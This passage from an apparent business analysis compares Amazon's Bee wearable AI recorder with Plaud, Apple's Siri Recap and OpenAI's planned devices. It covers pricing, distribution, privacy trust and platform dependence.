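
Amazon may not learn much about its own chances from Plaud's customers, however. Plaud sells mainly to professionals, who can charge a recorder to their employer or earn back its cost by billing an extra hour. It advertises savings of 260 hours a year, assuming that users save an hour every working day. Amazon's launch examples were about dish soap and family holidays. People may like those notes but not want to pay $144 a year for them.

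### What Amazon brings to the market, and what it lacks

Bee had eight employees when it joined Amazon in September 2025, according to T3. A team that small would normally struggle to reach many buyers, but Bee can use Amazon's own website, where its rivals also sell and where Amazon decides what to promote. Plaud built most of its business online and made its first major move into American shops only in July 2026, with displays at Best Buy that let people try the devices (Mitchell, 2026, *Plaud lands Best Buy stores push for AI note devices*). Outside the United States, Plaud has wider reach, with customers in more than 170 countries and over 1,000 shops stocking its recorders in Japan alone. Amazon launched the Frontier only in the United States.

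Amazon can also afford to make little or no money on the hardware. Sacra estimates Plaud's gross margin on devices at about 25%, so Plaud would have trouble matching a $75 price. Amazon's use of this strategy with Echo speakers helped put Alexa on hundreds of millions of devices, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that the company's devices business had lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021. Many customers used their speakers for timers and music and bought little through them. Bee's subscription looks like an attempt to avoid repeating those losses.

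Rao thinks Amazon is counting on Alexa+ and its own store to set Bee apart from the many other recorders. GeekWire reports that Amazon has been bringing Alexa+ to Sonos and Bose speakers, Samsung and LG televisions, and BMW cars, so the Alexa link could reach well beyond Echo speakers. None of Bee's small rivals can offer anything similar. It is unclear whether people want this. Asking Alexa+ about the last meeting is useful on the drive home, but a to-do list is easier to read on a phone.

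Michelson suggested that millions of conversations could also give Amazon an advantage in training AI. If Bee's encryption works and Amazon keeps Bee's promise not to train on customers' data, Amazon has given up that advantage. That seems right, because few people would wear a microphone whose recordings were used to train Amazon's models.

Amazon's biggest disadvantage is that it has no phone of its own. Its 2014 Fire Phone sold so badly that Amazon wrote off $170 million and discontinued it a year later. Bee therefore runs as an app on phones that Apple and Google control. Apple can transcribe speech in a protected part of the iPhone, pause Siri Recap when the owner puts on headphones and build the whole feature into the operating system, while Bee has only the access Apple gives outside developers. Apple could also put Siri Recap on cheaper watches in a year or two, and their owners would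 then get basic summaries without buying anything from Amazon.

Amazon also has to overcome distrust. Months before the launch, T3's reviewer predicted that Bee would eventually lead to "very specific Amazon recommendations", and it now does for subscribers who opt in. Plaud keeps more sensitive data than Bee because it stores the audio, but it doesn't run a shop that could profit from what people say. Some buyers will reasonably prefer a company that keeps their recordings to one that wants to sell them products. Apple has an easier time earning trust because it makes most of its money from devices and services. Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) describes privacy as a large part of how Apple hopes to stand out while it catches up in AI.

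### What OpenAI and Apple are preparing

OpenAI paid about $6.5 billion for io, Jony Ive's hardware startup, in 2025. In a February 2026 court filing, OpenAI said its first device wouldn't reach customers before the end of February 2027. The Information reported the same month that the device would probably be a speaker with a camera, priced between $200 and $300. A home speaker would compete more with the Echo than with the Frontier. But a later portable device could come with ChatGPT, which already has a huge number of users, many of whom talk to it every day.

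Apple may eventually compete with Bee through devices as well as Siri Recap. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that Apple was developing smart glasses, a pendant with a camera and AirPods with cameras, all of which would work with an iPhone. Reports about unreleased Apple products often get the general idea right and the date wrong, and some of these may never go on sale. The pendant would be the most direct competitor to the Frontier. It could capture the whiteboard as well as the conversation in a meeting, though other people in the room might object to the camera as well as the audio recording.
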